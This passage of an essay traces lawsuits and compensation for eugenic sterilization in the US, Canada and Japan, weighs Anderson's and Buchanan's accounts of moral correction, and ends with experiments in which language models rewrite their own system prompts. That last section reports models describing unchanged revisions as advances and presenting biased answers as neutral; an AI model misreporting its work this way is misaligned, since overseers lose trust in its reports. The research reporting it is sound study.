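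Lombardo thinks a real defense might have overturned the law. That seems optimistic, since Holmes accepted the legislature's general statements about heredity, and the Colony had many other patients to choose from for a test case. But an honest lawyer could at least have made the state prove its claims about Buck. Without one, the hearing mainly protected the people who wanted to sterilize her.

The Colony's first superintendent, Albert Priddy, had already faced a family with its own lawyer. In 1916 officials in Richmond committed Willie Mallory and two of her daughters as feebleminded. She later testified that the doctor who examined her said, "I can't get that woman in," and that a probation officer then suggested writing that she was "unable to control her nerves." Priddy sterilized Mallory and one of the daughters. When her husband, George, wrote to demand the return of the other daughter,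 Nannie, Priddy threatened to have him arrested.

The Mallorys' lawyer got Nannie out before anyone operated on her. Willie Mallory also sued Priddy for $5,000 and lost in 1918, but the judge reportedly warned Priddy not to sterilize anyone else until the law changed. Another superintendent recalled that the suit "frightened all the superintendents in the State" and promptly stopped all sterilization. He was exaggerating, because Priddy kept sterilizing patients and gave "pelvic disease" as the reason. Still, the Mallorys' failed local suit probably restrained Virginia's doctors more than Buck's Supreme Court case did.

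The experience also led Priddy to seek a law that would protect him from the next lawsuit, and a test case, which became *Buck v. Bell*, to confirm the law before he operated again.

### What *Skinner* left standing

Jack Skinner's case reached the Supreme Court before anyone had operated on him, and his lawyers, unlike Buck's, were trying to win. Oklahoma had convicted him once of stealing chickens and twice of armed robbery. A 1935 law let the state sterilize people with three convictions for felonies "involving moral turpitude." Skinner's jury had to decide only whether a vasectomy would harm his general health.

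In *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Skinner, but the majority did so on narrow grounds. Oklahoma's sterilization law exempted embezzlers, so a stranger who repeatedly stole money could be sterilized, while a clerk who repeatedly took the same amount from his employer's till could not. The state did not try to argue that thieves had heritable traits that embezzlers lacked. The Court held that treating the two differently violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

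The majority declined to decide whether criminal tendencies were inherited, whether Skinner deserved a hearing on that question, or whether sterilization was cruel and unusual punishment. It left Oklahoma's courts to decide whether they could save the law by removing the exemption, which could have meant sterilizing embezzlers too. Chief Justice Harlan Stone would have ruled for Skinner on the ground that he had no chance to show that his tendencies were not heritable. But Stone also cited *Buck* to say that a state could "undoubtedly" stop people from passing on socially injurious tendencies.

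*Buck* and the laws that applied to patients in institutions therefore survived, and the Supreme Court has never overruled *Buck*. *Skinner* did not help the women whom North Carolina sterilized in growing numbers after the war.

Still, the opinion called marriage and procreation "one of the basic civil rights of man," language that later judges could rely on. It also warned that sterilization in the wrong hands could cause whole groups to disappear. Holmes had described sterilization as a "lesser" sacrifice that the people concerned often did not feel to be one.

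### Why so few sued

For about thirty years after *Skinner*, victims had little success in court. Many did not know they had been sterilized. Buck's sister Doris, whom the Colony also sterilized, believed the operation had removed her appendix and spent years trying to have children. She learned the truth only in old age.

Others knew but were still in the institution's power. After her operation, Buck went to work as a domestic servant, but she had to visit the Colony's doctor every year, and a complaint about her behavior could have sent her back. A diagnosis of feeblemindedness also discredited a witness before she spoke, and if the law considered her incompetent, she might need someone else to sue on her behalf.

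Former patients of the Colony sued Virginia in 1980, but the federal judge declined to reconsider the old law because the Supreme Court had upheld it. Under a 1985 settlement, the state paid for a publicity campaign and a confidential telephone line for people who wanted to know whether they had been sterilized. It did not agree to contact known patients individually or to pay for surgery to reverse the operations.

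By the 1970s, some organizations were ready to bring such cases, including the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group in Alabama, and the National Welfare Rights Organization, which had 125,000 members. They had money and lawyers and did not depend on the hospitals they were suing.

### The Relf sisters

On June 14, 1973, Minnie Lee Relf, 14, and her sister Mary Alice, 12, were sterilized in Montgomery, Alabama. Their mother could not read or write. She had signed a consent form with an "X" after a federally funded family-planning agency told her it was for birth control shots, according to Who Built America?'s *Welfare activists win sterilization case*, a 1974 press report. Their father sued for damages, newspapers reported the story, and other cases began to emerge.

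Congress had required federally funded family planning to be voluntary, but the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare had no specific rules on sterilization. It published guidelines on August 3, seven weeks after the girls' operations. The Southern Poverty Law Center and the National Welfare Rights Organization challenged the regulations that followed, saying they still permitted coercion.

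In *Relf v. Weinberger* (1974), Judge Gerhard Gesell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that doctors and officials had pressured an "indefinite number" of poor people into sterilization by threatening to cut off their benefits. One doctor had refused to treat a woman in childbirth unless she agreed to have her tubes tied afterwards. Gesell also estimated that federal programs paid to sterilize 100,000 to 150,000 low-income people a year. That figure includes people who wanted the operation, though accounts of the case often quote it as a count of victims.

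Gesell barred federal funding for sterilizing anyone legally incompetent to consent because of age or mental condition, even if a parent or guardian agreed. Competent adults had to be told aloud at the outset, before signing anything, that they would not lose their benefits if they refused. The same notice had to appear at the top of the consent form.

The two girls could not obtain this order themselves. Gesell had ruled that plaintiffs who were already sterile lacked standing (the right to bring the case) because the new regulations could no longer harm them. He let the girls' older sister Katie represent the people still at risk. Officials had tried to sterilize her too, but she had escaped by locking herself in her room.

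In 1977 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit threw out Gesell's orders in *Relf v. Weinberger* because the department had withdrawn the disputed regulations, which left nothing to decide. But the department kept the interim rules it had been following since April 1974, which were stricter than Gesell had required. They included a freeze on federal funding for almost all sterilizations of people under 21. Permanent rules issued in 1978 kept that age limit and added a 30-day waiting period.

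The age limit protected girls like the Relfs, but it also overrode the wishes of some women who understood sterilization and wanted it. *Memorandum of Decision*, a 1977 court opinion, concerns a young woman who wanted to be sterilized because another pregnancy would endanger her health. Her psychiatrist and obstetrician said she understood the operation, but she was too young for federal funding.

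### Ten women in Los Angeles

Consent rules protect patients only as well as hospitals apply them. In *Madrigal v. Quilligan*, filed in 1975, ten women of Mexican origin sued over sterilizations at a large public hospital in Los Angeles. Cardenas, in *Who Makes the Decision to Sterilize Mexican Women?*, reconstructs the case from court records. Guadalupe Acosta's baby was stillborn in 1973, and she found out months later that doctors had also sterilized her. Staff told Consuelo Hermosillo that she needed the operation to avoid dying in a future pregnancy, and she signed the consent form just before surgery.

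Bernard Rosenfeld, a doctor at the hospital, testified that colleagues persistently pushed pregnant women to accept sterilization. The operations were not done under a eugenic law, and the doctors said they had acted for the patients' safety. The women were asked 201 written questions, including whether they received public aid. The doctors who had operated on them replied that they had no independent memory of the surgery.

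The judge ruled for the doctors in 1978. He accepted that the women had suffered, but he blamed poor communication and gave weight to the forms they had signed. If a court treats a signature as enough to prove consent, a patient will have great difficulty showing that she signed because she was frightened, in labor or unable to read the form.

The women lost their lawsuit, but state officials agreed to provide new consent forms in Spanish, at a sixth-grade reading level, with a prominent warning that the operation was permanent. Cardenas credits the plaintiffs with forcing a revision of the federal regulations, though the changes she describes came from California's health officials.

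### Leilani Muir against Alberta

The Canadian province of Alberta sterilized 2,832 people between 1928 and 1972 under a eugenic law. One of them was Leilani Muir, who was 14 when surgeons operated on her in 1959. *Leilani Muir versus the Philosopher King* notes that John MacEachran signed the order for her sterilization. He was a professor of philosophy, so training in careful reflection was evidently not enough to prevent the mistake.

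Muir left the institution in 1965 against medical advice. City Museum Edmonton's *Leilani Muir and Eugenics in Alberta* (2023) recounts that she learned from a medical test that she was sterile and spent years trying to have the damage reversed. Later intelligence tests put her in the normal range. In January 1996 Justice Joanne Veit awarded her C$740,780 in damages and C$230,000 in costs. Veit found that Alberta had ignored the limits of its own law, and that calling Muir a moron had humiliated her "every day of her life."

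The judgment gave other victims a ruling to rely on. By 1999 more than 950 claims had followed, according to Lexpert, a Canadian legal magazine, on behalf of about a third of everyone the province had sterilized. The judgment did not establish a new rule of consent, nor did it end the practice, because Alberta had repealed the law 24 years before the ruling.

In March 1998 the Alberta government proposed a bill to limit what it would have to pay. According to a government news release, the bill would have covered about 700 pending claims and left Muir's award unchanged. It would also have overridden the claimants' constitutional rights. After a public outcry, the government withdrew the bill within about a day. Alberta's politicians had apparently not expected voters to care so much about former patients of mental institutions.

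### Payments by American states

North Carolina became the first American state to compensate victims in 2013, when its legislature set aside $10 million. Elaine Riddick, one of the best-known claimants, was 14 when the state sterilized her in 1968, just after she gave birth to a child conceived in rape. Her grandmother had marked the consent form with an "X." Riddick sued and lost before a jury in 1983. In 2011 she told her story to a committee the governor had appointed to consider compensation.

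Victims had help in bringing this about. A historian had gained access to the eugenics board's sealed records, and a Winston-Salem newspaper used them in a series of articles in 2002. The governor apologized that year. The records showed how the program had worked, and victims like Riddick made it much harder for legislators to treat it as a matter of the past.

Virginia agreed in 2015 to pay surviving victims $25,000 each, 32 years after Carrie Buck's death. California followed in 2021 with a $7.5 million program. State compensation laws tended to cover only people who could be matched to a particular state program. North Carolina turned away some victims because county officials had arranged their operations without the state board. California's law did not cover the women in Los Angeles because their hospital belonged to the county.

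North Carolina paid a little over 200 people, roughly 3 percent of those it had sterilized. Alberta's claimants did much better, partly because they sued sooner, while more of them were still alive.

### Japan

Japan's Eugenic Protection Act of 1948 stated that its purpose was to prevent the birth of "inferior" descendants. It allowed doctors to sterilize people without their consent if a review board approved. The government counts about a third of the operations as consensual, according to CathNews' *Japan's top court rules eugenics law unconstitutional* (2024), though victims' lawyers dispute how free that consent was.

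Disabled people helped end Japan's eugenics law by campaigning against it for years. In 1994 one of them, Yuho Asaka, embarrassed the Japanese government by denouncing the law at a forum held alongside the United Nations population conference in Cairo. Parliament dropped the eugenic provisions in 1996 but offered victims neither an apology nor money. For two decades, the government told those who asked that the operations had been legal at the time.

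In January 2018 a woman in her sixties, whom doctors had sterilized at 15, sued the state in Sendai. Other victims also sued, and in April 2019 parliament passed a law offering each victim 3.2 million yen, then about $29,000. Only about 1,100 people had qualified by the Supreme Court's judgment five years later. The national government had not written to victims that they could apply. Many were old or disabled, had never told their families, or may not have known why they were childless.

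The lawsuits faced a serious obstacle because Japanese law extinguished claims for damages 20 years after the wrongful act. The last known operation was in 1993, so the limit had passed for all known victims by 2013, five years before the first suit. Regional courts mostly agreed that the eugenics law had been unconstitutional, but Malay Mail (2024) reports that they were divided on the time limit. Some judges therefore ruled that the state had violated victims' rights but did not owe them damages.

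On July 3, 2024, the Supreme Court of Japan dismissed the state's appeal against an Osaka ruling in favor of victims and overturned a Sendai ruling against them. It held that the eugenic provisions violated the constitutional rights to respect as an individual and to equality, and that legislators had acted illegally in passing them. It also held that courts could refuse to apply the time limit when applying it would be "extremely contrary to the principles of justice and fairness."

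The Japanese ruling went much further than the American cases. In *Skinner*, the court objected that the sterilization law exempted embezzlers, and in *Relf*, the court relied on the wording of funding statutes, but the Japanese court said the state had no right to forcibly sterilize anyone. Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, met victims two weeks later and apologized.

That October parliament passed a second compensation law, which took effect in January 2025. It pays 15 million yen (about $100,000) to each person sterilized, nearly five times the earlier amount, and 5 million yen to their spouses. Relatives can claim for victims who have died. People who had abortions under the eugenics law can receive 2 million yen. Claims are open until January 2030, but the state still depends largely on victims or their families to come forward.

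The delays between surgery and redress show how much depended on a victim's living long enough.

| Victim | Operation | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrie Buck, Virginia | 1927 | Lost in 1927; died in 1983 | No redress in her lifetime |
| Jack Skinner, Oklahoma | None | Won in 1942 | Stopped beforehand |
| Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf, Alabama | 1973 | New consent rules in 1974 | Under 1 year, for the rules only |
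| Guadalupe Acosta, California | 1973 | Lost in 1978, but the state revised its forms | No damages |
| Leilani Muir, Alberta | 1959 | Won damages in 1996 | 37 years |
| Elaine Riddick, North Carolina | 1968 | State payments began in 2014 | 46 years |
| Saburo Kita (a pseudonym), Japan | 1957 | Supreme Court judgment in 2024 | 67 years |

### Had opinion already moved?

A skeptic could say that something else repaired the values, and that victims won in court only when the public already agreed with them. Alberta and Japan had both repealed their laws before the successful lawsuits began. By the time of Muir's verdict, Alberta had admitted that it sterilized her wrongfully and owed her damages. A judge in 1930 might have heard the same story and awarded her nothing.

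This is largely right about the end of the eugenic programs, but victims also needed a receptive audience. In 1918, the Mallorys told a Virginia jury much the same kind of story that the Relfs told the country in 1973, and the jury sided with the doctor.

But the skeptic's account leaves out what happened in 1973. Congress had already written into law that sterilization should be voluntary, yet doctors were still threatening women with the loss of their benefits, and the department paying for the operations had no rules to prevent it. HHS, the department's successor, says that the guidelines came after national attention to coercion. Changed opinion made officials willing to act, but they needed the Relfs to show them that something was wrong. Patients were the people best able to detect the error. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has argued more generally that the oppressed must take part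 in correcting moral errors.

Japan is a harder case for the skeptic. If the 1996 repeal had meant that the government now saw the operations as a grave wrong, it could have offered compensation without waiting for a lawsuit. It offered none for 22 years, then passed its first compensation law 15 months after the first victim sued. Legislators had been willing to repeal an embarrassing law, but they acknowledged the harm it had done only because victims pressed them to.

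Even established rules can fail when victims struggle to be heard. *Controlling Reproduction and Disrupting Family Formation*, a study based on interviews, cites an investigation that found at least 144 women in California prisons were sterilized without proper consent between 2005 and 2012. One of the prison doctors, James Heinrich, defended the expense as small "compared to what you save in welfare paying for these unwanted children." Journalists published the women's accounts while most of the women were still alive, and California included prisoners in its 2021 compensation law, 16 years after the first of these sterilizations.

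## Why outsiders can catch errors that reflection misses

Outsiders can sometimes correct a group's values simply because they know something the group doesn't. Carrie Buck knew that a man had raped her, but the judges who allowed Virginia to sterilize her did not, and they could not have learned it by studying genetics or by checking their principles against one another.

Two philosophers offer fuller explanations. Elizabeth Anderson, who has studied the abolition of slavery, thinks that having power over people distorts moral reasoning, so the powerful rarely correct themselves until those people resist. Allen Buchanan, who has studied eugenics, thinks that people with fairly ordinary morals supported terrible policies because they trusted experts who told them falsehoods. If Buchanan is right, better evidence might have been enough to end eugenics. The record fits Anderson's account of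 what went wrong better than Buchanan's, but only partly fits her account of the remedy.

### Anderson on slavery

Anderson (2015), in *Moral bias and corrective practices*, asks what changed American minds about slavery. White abolitionists used methods that moral philosophers still recommend, and she argues that these mostly failed.

Abolitionists appealed to principles such as the Golden Rule and the equality of all people before God. Slaveholders could accept both and deny that slavery violated either. Abolitionists also asked slaveholders to imagine changing places with a slave, but a man who believed that Black people needed masters could imagine being Black and conclude that he would want a master. Reflective equilibrium did not clearly favor abolition either, because slaveholders could make their principles and judgments fit together by relying on assumptions about authority, the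 Bible and race. Many white abolitionists shared some of those assumptions.

Anderson argues that people with unaccountable power over others find it very hard to tell what is right from what they want. As the philosopher Agnes Tam describes Anderson's account in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, when a principle threatens powerful people's interests, they bend either the principle or the facts until the principle no longer applies, often without noticing.

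Even someone who opposes an injustice can be biased about how to end it. The French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet opposed slavery as a violation of universal human rights, yet he proposed to free slaves over several decades. He imagined that if they were all freed at once, they would form mobs and take revenge, and the colonies' economy would collapse. But he wanted women to have equal rights immediately. In *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), a Prindle Institute for Ethics podcast interview, Anderson infers from this contrast that he was biased.

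The comparison doesn't prove it, since Condorcet could have replied that he expected no violence from women. But he also thought the slaves' masters, whom he knew to be guilty of rape and murder, would be suitable to teach them how to use their freedom. He had little contact with the slaves, and nobody in his position had to listen to them.

Anderson therefore argues that people under a system of power have to resist it in ways the powerful can't ignore. She calls this *contention*, and it includes escapes, strikes, boycotts, petitions and rebellion as well as argument. Contention interrupts ordinary life, which gives the powerful a reason to respond. It also supplies evidence. Slaveholders claimed that slaves were better off than free workers in the North, but slaves kept escaping north, and free workers did not move south to become slaves. Katie Relf gave officials in Alabama similar evidence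 when she locked herself in her room to avoid sterilization.

Those who resist can also correct their allies. White abolitionists tended to see slavery as cruelty that called for pity and protection. Black abolitionists replied that they wanted equal political and legal rights.

Evidence alone may not settle much, because someone has to interpret it. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, treats the years after emancipation in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as "experiments in living," or practical tests of a moral rule by people who have to live under it. White observers saw freed people refuse to work long hours on plantations and concluded that they were not ready for freedom. According to Tam's summary of Anderson's *The social epistemology of morality* (2016), the freed people were recovering from injuries, growing their own food and spending time with their families. They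 wanted to be their own bosses, which white people admired in one another. Anderson concludes that freed people won more freedom by disputing the terms of their work than white abolitionists' abstract arguments would have given them.

Eugenicists interpreted what they saw in much the same way. Field-workers who visited a poor family recorded its poverty as a symptom of bad heredity, and the family had no chance to add its own account.

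Anderson compares contention to blinding in medical trials, where neither doctors nor patients know who is getting the real drug. Blinding removes one known source of error, so the result deserves more confidence, though it isn't guaranteed to be true.

### Buchanan on false beliefs

Many people think the lesson of eugenics is that its supporters sacrificed individuals to the general good and should have taken rights more seriously. Buchanan, in *Institutions, Beliefs and Ethics*, a 2007 article, reduces this lesson to the slogan "More Kant, less Bentham!" and rejects it. (Kant stressed duties to individuals, and Bentham wanted to maximize total happiness.)

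Buchanan claims that many eugenicists believed in rights. They also held false factual beliefs, such as that the unfit were multiplying fast enough to endanger society. These beliefs let them override or deny people's rights without giving up the idea of rights. Buchanan describes three ways they did this.

| Reasoning | Moral idea | What eugenicists added |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Rights may give way in a catastrophe | Hereditary defect is such a catastrophe |
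| Self-defense | Society may act early against people who threaten it | The unfit threaten society by having children |
| Moral status | Some rights belong only to those with certain capacities | The feebleminded lack those capacities |

Justice Holmes used something like the emergency argument when he compared sterilization with compulsory vaccination.

The false beliefs reached the public through doctors, scientists and others with a claim to expertise. Ordinary people can't check most of what they believe about heredity, so they have to trust somebody, and here their trust was misplaced. Buchanan concludes that moral philosophers should pay more attention to how institutions spread the beliefs that moral judgments depend on. He calls this study *social moral epistemology*.

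In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell describe a manual that instructed schoolteachers in Nazi Germany to instill the Golden Rule in their pupils, but to make clear that it applied only to "racial comrades." A child could sincerely learn and follow this rule, and it would do nothing to protect a Jewish neighbor.

Buchanan and Powell add that propaganda comparing people to vermin is evidence that most people already think human beings deserve some consideration. Otherwise, nobody would need to persuade them that the victims were less than human. Buchanan and Anderson therefore agree that a good principle does not protect people whom the believer has excluded from it.

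In an online discussion of Buchanan's article, Phil Reed objected that the article shows only that eugenics was compatible with a belief in rights. He also pointed out that Buchanan never considers whether eugenicists talked about an emergency because they believed in one or because such talk justified what they already wanted to do. Stephen Kershnar complained that Buchanan gives no argument that better institutions would have prevented the error.

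Reed's point about rationalization is central to the disagreement with Anderson. If eugenicists believed in an emergency because experts had misled them, better experts could have corrected them, but if they believed in it because it was convenient, they would probably have found another reason. Forst (2021), in *Knowing What Justice Means and Being Committed to It*, raises a similar question about Buchanan's later work on false beliefs and injustice, asking how firmly people can grasp the principles of justice if they are blind to the injustice around them.

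In *The epistemology of justice*, Anderson argues that unjust institutions survive partly because biased reasoning and ideology entrench false beliefs about the world. She and Buchanan disagree about how much those beliefs depend on the interests of the people who hold them.

### What the history of eugenics supports

If Buchanan is right, we would expect support for sterilization to have fallen after scientists discredited the evidence for eugenics, as the news spread through sources people trusted. Anderson's account suggests instead that the people in charge would have found other reasons to continue until somebody stopped them.

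Buchanan can point to believers such as Goddard and Brigham, who changed their views as the evidence collapsed. He can also say that the news spread poorly, since a Swedish doctor who trusted his textbooks would still have been misinformed around 1970.

Officials in California, Sweden and Japan often approved sterilizations without believing that the patient's condition was hereditary. If a practice continues after its factual justification is gone, that justification was probably not what kept it going.

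Anderson's remedy fits eugenics less well, because people in institutions for the feebleminded never organized anything like the mass resistance she describes. Catholics and Labour MPs blocked sterilization in Britain, military defeat ended it in Germany, and it faded in California during a reorganization. Victims' testimony did more to bring about consent rules and compensation, and these offer the most support for Anderson's claim that the oppressed must take part.

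The two accounts may also be right about different people. A voter who had never met a patient and believed what doctors said about heredity fits Buchanan's account, and a good newspaper article might have changed her mind. A superintendent with a crowded institution and a tight budget is closer to Anderson's slaveholder. He had his own reasons to want the operations, and he met the patients every day without seeing what was wrong.

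### The case for reasoning

Other philosophers give reasoning much more credit. In *The expanding circle*, Singer argues that altruism began as an inherited drive to protect relatives and neighbors, and that reasoning has since extended it to strangers. Once people have to justify their conduct to others, those others won't accept "because it benefits me" as a reason, and it becomes hard to explain why only one's own family or tribe should count.

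In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, the philosopher Michael Huemer argues that values have become more liberal over human history because liberalism is objectively correct and people have gradually recognized it. His examples, quoted in the blog post *Testing Moral Progress*, include slavery, torture, war and women's suffrage. He says it is hard to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved the other way.

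Attitudes to sterilization did move the other way in the early twentieth century, when dozens of American states and several European countries gave officials new power to sterilize people. This does not refute Huemer, because a trend that has lasted for millennia can survive a reversal of a few decades. *Explaining historical moral convergence* (Hopster, 2019) disputes his explanation and argues that the same history makes better sense if no moral truths exist independently of human minds. But even if Huemer is right that people discovered moral truths, the overall trend doesn't show whether believers found them by reflecting or learned them from their critics.

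Individual conversions are more useful for this question. William Henry Brisbane, a South Carolina slaveholder, edited a Baptist newspaper in 1835 and used it to attack opponents of slavery. According to Furman University's *William Henry Brisbane*, he turned against slavery after failing to refute the antislavery arguments of Francis Wayland, a prominent Baptist educator. He moved north and freed his slaves. The Wisconsin Historical Society's *A former slaveholder explains how he became an abolitionist, 1840* introduces the speech in which he explained his change of mind.

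Brisbane had power over other people and plenty to lose, so his conversion counts against any strong version of Anderson's thesis. It doesn't show that he would have changed his mind by himself, since he was answering a critic. Wayland and Brisbane were both Baptists, so Wayland could appeal to much that they shared.

Persuasion generally requires a relevant shared premise. Without one, a critic can only assert that the believer is wrong. Hyacinth Morgan's point about hemophilia in the royal families had some force because eugenicists claimed to care about hereditary disease, whoever had it. It would have had none against someone who openly said that the poor should not have children because they were poor. Outside critics also rely on reflection, because the believer still has to recognize the contradiction and decide what to give up.

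### How far abolition generalizes

Anderson draws large conclusions from a few cases, mostly from American slavery. Slaves rebelled throughout history without ending slavery, so resistance is not sufficient. In the American South, slaveholders gave up their slaves because they lost a war.

Moral errors can sometimes be corrected without resistance from the victims. Animals, young children and future generations can't organize boycotts, yet many countries have laws to protect them. Somebody must have reasoned or sympathized on their behalf. This matters for eugenics because some of the people doctors sterilized had disabilities that would have made it hard for them to campaign.

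Anderson has also used Britain's abolition of the slave trade as an example, but Tam argues that it doesn't fit her theory. Most people who signed petitions and gave up sugar between 1787 and 1807 were white Britons. Black abolitionists such as Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano took part, but they were a small minority.

Tam also doubts that the British public had to learn that slavery was wrong. She cites historians who found that many Britons already believed it, and notes that the slave trade's defenders in Parliament avoided questions of justice and talked about the economy. She thinks people tolerated a practice they privately disliked because they followed what other Britons expected of them. The abolitionists succeeded by making the trade a source of national shame.

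Tam's account resembles what happened to American geneticists, many of whom privately doubted eugenics for years before politics prompted them to say so. If she is right, a group can sometimes correct itself once its members learn that others share their doubts. But this works only for errors that many members have already noticed.

Even so, correction does not look dependable. The historian Christopher Brown told the 80,000 Hours podcast that abolition depended on such an unlikely combination of political, social and religious circumstances that it might easily never have taken off. His account is a problem both for philosophers who expect reason to win eventually and for anyone who expects resistance to.

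### A model of shared blind spots

A calculation shows why one outside critic can be worth more than many careful insiders. Suppose five institutions, such as a review board, a medical journal, a university department, a court and a newspaper, examine a doctrine, and each has a 0.3 probability of missing a serious error. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that all five miss it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.002.

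Now suppose the five share a blind spot. With probability 0.2, the error lies in an assumption they all accept, and all five miss it. Otherwise, each misses it independently with probability 0.125. A single check is as reliable as before, because it still misses the error with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. But the probability that all five miss it is now 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125⁵, or about 0.2, which is more than eighty times the probability if their misses were fully independent (0.3⁵, or about 0.0024).

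| Number of checks | Chance that all miss, if independent | Chance that all miss, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.000006 | 0.20 |

Testing the checks one at a time would show no difference between the two columns. Adding more insiders hardly helps once there are a few of them. But adding one critic who doesn't share the assumption, and who misses half of all errors, would lower the chance that everyone misses the error from 0.2 to 0.1. Even a critic who missed nine errors out of ten would lower it to 0.18, which no number of additional insiders could do.

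I chose these probabilities for illustration, and nobody has measured them for eugenics.

Real blind spots also vary in degree, and outsiders have their own. Morgan opposed sterilization but helped preserve another error by favoring confinement.

The model does explain why so many safeguards failed. Carrie Buck's case went before the Colony's board and three courts, which looks like four separate checks. All of them relied on a diagnosis that her own lawyer had declined to dispute. A eugenicist who examined his values five times over was in a similar position, because he began each time from the same premises. (Researchers have tested whether the same is true of language models that review their own work.)

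### Detection, standing and uptake

Noticing an error is not enough to correct it. In one clear case, David Heron pointed out errors in 1913, but his critique was not taken up. A critic also needs *standing*, which means that the people he criticizes are obliged to answer him. Anderson argues that the powerless must be able to make claims that the powerful "cannot ignore or dismiss." She says that powerful people who can act with impunity may wall themselves off from criticism.

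Suppose the checks together miss an error with probability *m*, and the people in charge act on a detected error with probability *u*. The error survives with probability 1 − (1 − *m*)*u*. With five excellent, independent checks and officials who act on one finding in ten, it survives about 90 percent of the time. With a single check that misses 30 percent of errors and officials who act on nine findings in ten, it survives 37 percent of the time. Making officials respond to criticism can therefore help a society more than adding better critics.

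Officials rarely treat all critics alike. If they act on 90 percent of the errors found by the five insiders with a shared blind spot, the error survives 28 percent of the time. Adding the outsider who catches half of all errors reduces this to 27 percent if officials act on only 10 percent of what he finds, and to 19 percent if they act on 90 percent, as they do for the insiders.

Sterilized patients were outsiders whom nobody listened to, because their diagnosis gave officials a reason to dismiss them, even though they were the people best able to refute it. The Relf sisters knew no more than many earlier victims, but they had lawyers and a court that would make a government department respond.

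Critics can get a correction adopted by persuading people, which requires common ground, or by compelling them, which requires power. Sir Hilton Young, the British health minister, still thought sterilization desirable when he shelved it, so his opponents had changed his actions but not his beliefs. Compulsion protects people quickly, but only while the pressure lasts. Persuasion lasts longer, but it can fail even with intelligent people, as it did with Ronald Fisher, who heard the arguments and remained unmoved.

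The formula also leaves out the harm of obeying critics who are wrong. Officials who had to act on every complaint would abandon good policies along with bad ones.

### When society spreads the error

People learned eugenics from one another, so it was not a private mistake that society later corrected. A eugenicist who had thought entirely for himself might have done less harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "Fitter Family" contests at American county fairs, where families competed for prizes much as livestock did. German scientists and policymakers visited the United States to study American methods. Eugenicists formed societies, distributed pamphlets, lobbied legislators and arranged a test case, much as abolitionists had.

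This is a serious objection to trusting social correction in general, and Anderson (2014) accepts part of it. In *Interview by Simon Cushing*, she says that social movements are not progressive in themselves, and asks what distinguishes the ones that lead to moral learning. She suggests asking whether a movement is "speaking truth to power."

That test is hard to apply from the inside. Eugenicists in Britain could say that they were telling an unwelcome truth to churches and timid politicians. American unions had less power than the employers they fought, but they helped shut out immigrants who had even less. A movement may challenge somebody powerful, but we can't infer from that who will be harmed if it wins.

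It would also be circular to call pressure "corrective" whenever it pushed people toward our own values, because social correction could then never fail. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, tries to avoid this by judging the process of change instead of its result. A change deserves more trust if it came about through a process that reduces bias, or through experiments in living.

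Social pressure is evidence that a policy is harmful only to the extent that the pressure is more likely when the policy is harmful. Suppose people subject to a policy protest with probability 0.8 if it harms them and 0.2 if it doesn't. A protest then multiplies the odds of harm by four, so someone who had put the probability of harm at 50 percent should raise it to 80 percent. But the county fairs would have awarded their prizes whether or not fitness was hereditary, so their popularity made eugenics more persuasive without being evidence that it was true.

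Some pressure that happened to produce good results also does badly on this test. Geneticists' revulsion at the Nazis did not depend on the facts about race crossing, and Catholic doctrine opposed sterilization whether or not the woman wanted it. The testimony of sterilized women does better, because a woman who had chosen the operation and was glad of it had no reason to sue.

It also matters whether the people under pressure can reply, because silencing them removes information that could show the pressure is mistaken. Nazi teachers told children whom to exclude from the Golden Rule, and the people excluded could not answer in the classroom. A lawsuit, by contrast, lets both sides present evidence, at least when the lawyers are honest.

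These tests help with another of Kershnar's objections to Buchanan. If institutions should examine dangerous ideas more strictly, somebody has to decide which ideas are dangerous, and Kershnar points out that Buchanan's political opponents would choose different ones. But institutions can ask whether the affected people can answer without first deciding who is right. That test would have allowed sterilization for the Swedish women who requested it freely and stopped it for those who had to accept it to leave an institution.

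But people can disagree about who is affected. Eugenicists said they were speaking for children who would otherwise be born to parents they considered unfit, and for future generations who would have to support them. Concern for those who can't speak for themselves is often admirable, and it motivates laws against cruelty to animals. It is also easy to abuse, because future generations can't contradict anyone who claims to represent them, whereas the women in the institutions could have said what they wanted.

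Some patients were too severely disabled to have said so themselves and needed someone to speak for them. Even relatives were not a safe choice. Elaine Riddick's grandmother and the Relf sisters' mother each marked a consent form with an "X."

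## Experiments on AI models that review themselves

A eugenicist who examined his own values started from the same premises each time. Language models may have the same difficulty, and they are easier to test than people because researchers can run one model many times and control what it reads. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own standing instructions with nobody correcting them. No model adopted a harmful value, but the models were poor judges of their own progress. One made 101 revisions in a row and described them as advances, yet a blind test of 20 of these revisions detected no difference in its answers.

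Other experiments mostly had similar results. Models overlook errors in their own text, sometimes favor answers labeled as coming from their own company's models, and let their values bias answers that they present as neutral. Outside input can correct some of these problems, but models also follow it when it is wrong.

### Six models and an empty prompt

A *system prompt* is the set of instructions a model reads before every conversation. In Stroganov's experiment, each model started with an empty one. It drafted a new prompt, held test conversations with a copy of itself running on the draft, and wrote down what it found. It then adopted or rejected the draft. After adopting one, it left a message for its successor, and the process began again from the new prompt. A run ended when the model declared that no further change would help or reached a limit, usually 20 versions. The model revised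 only its written instructions, and its network stayed the same throughout.

Each run used one of three instructions. Under "freedom," the model had no goal and could do whatever it liked with the tools, including nothing. Under "happiness," it had to create a happier version of itself, with the instruction specifying that this meant the model's happiness, not the user's. Under "improvement," it had to create a better version of itself and decide what "better" meant. Each model had three runs with each instruction, for a total of 54.

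| Model | Stopped by itself: freedom | Happiness | Improvement | Drafts it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 68% |
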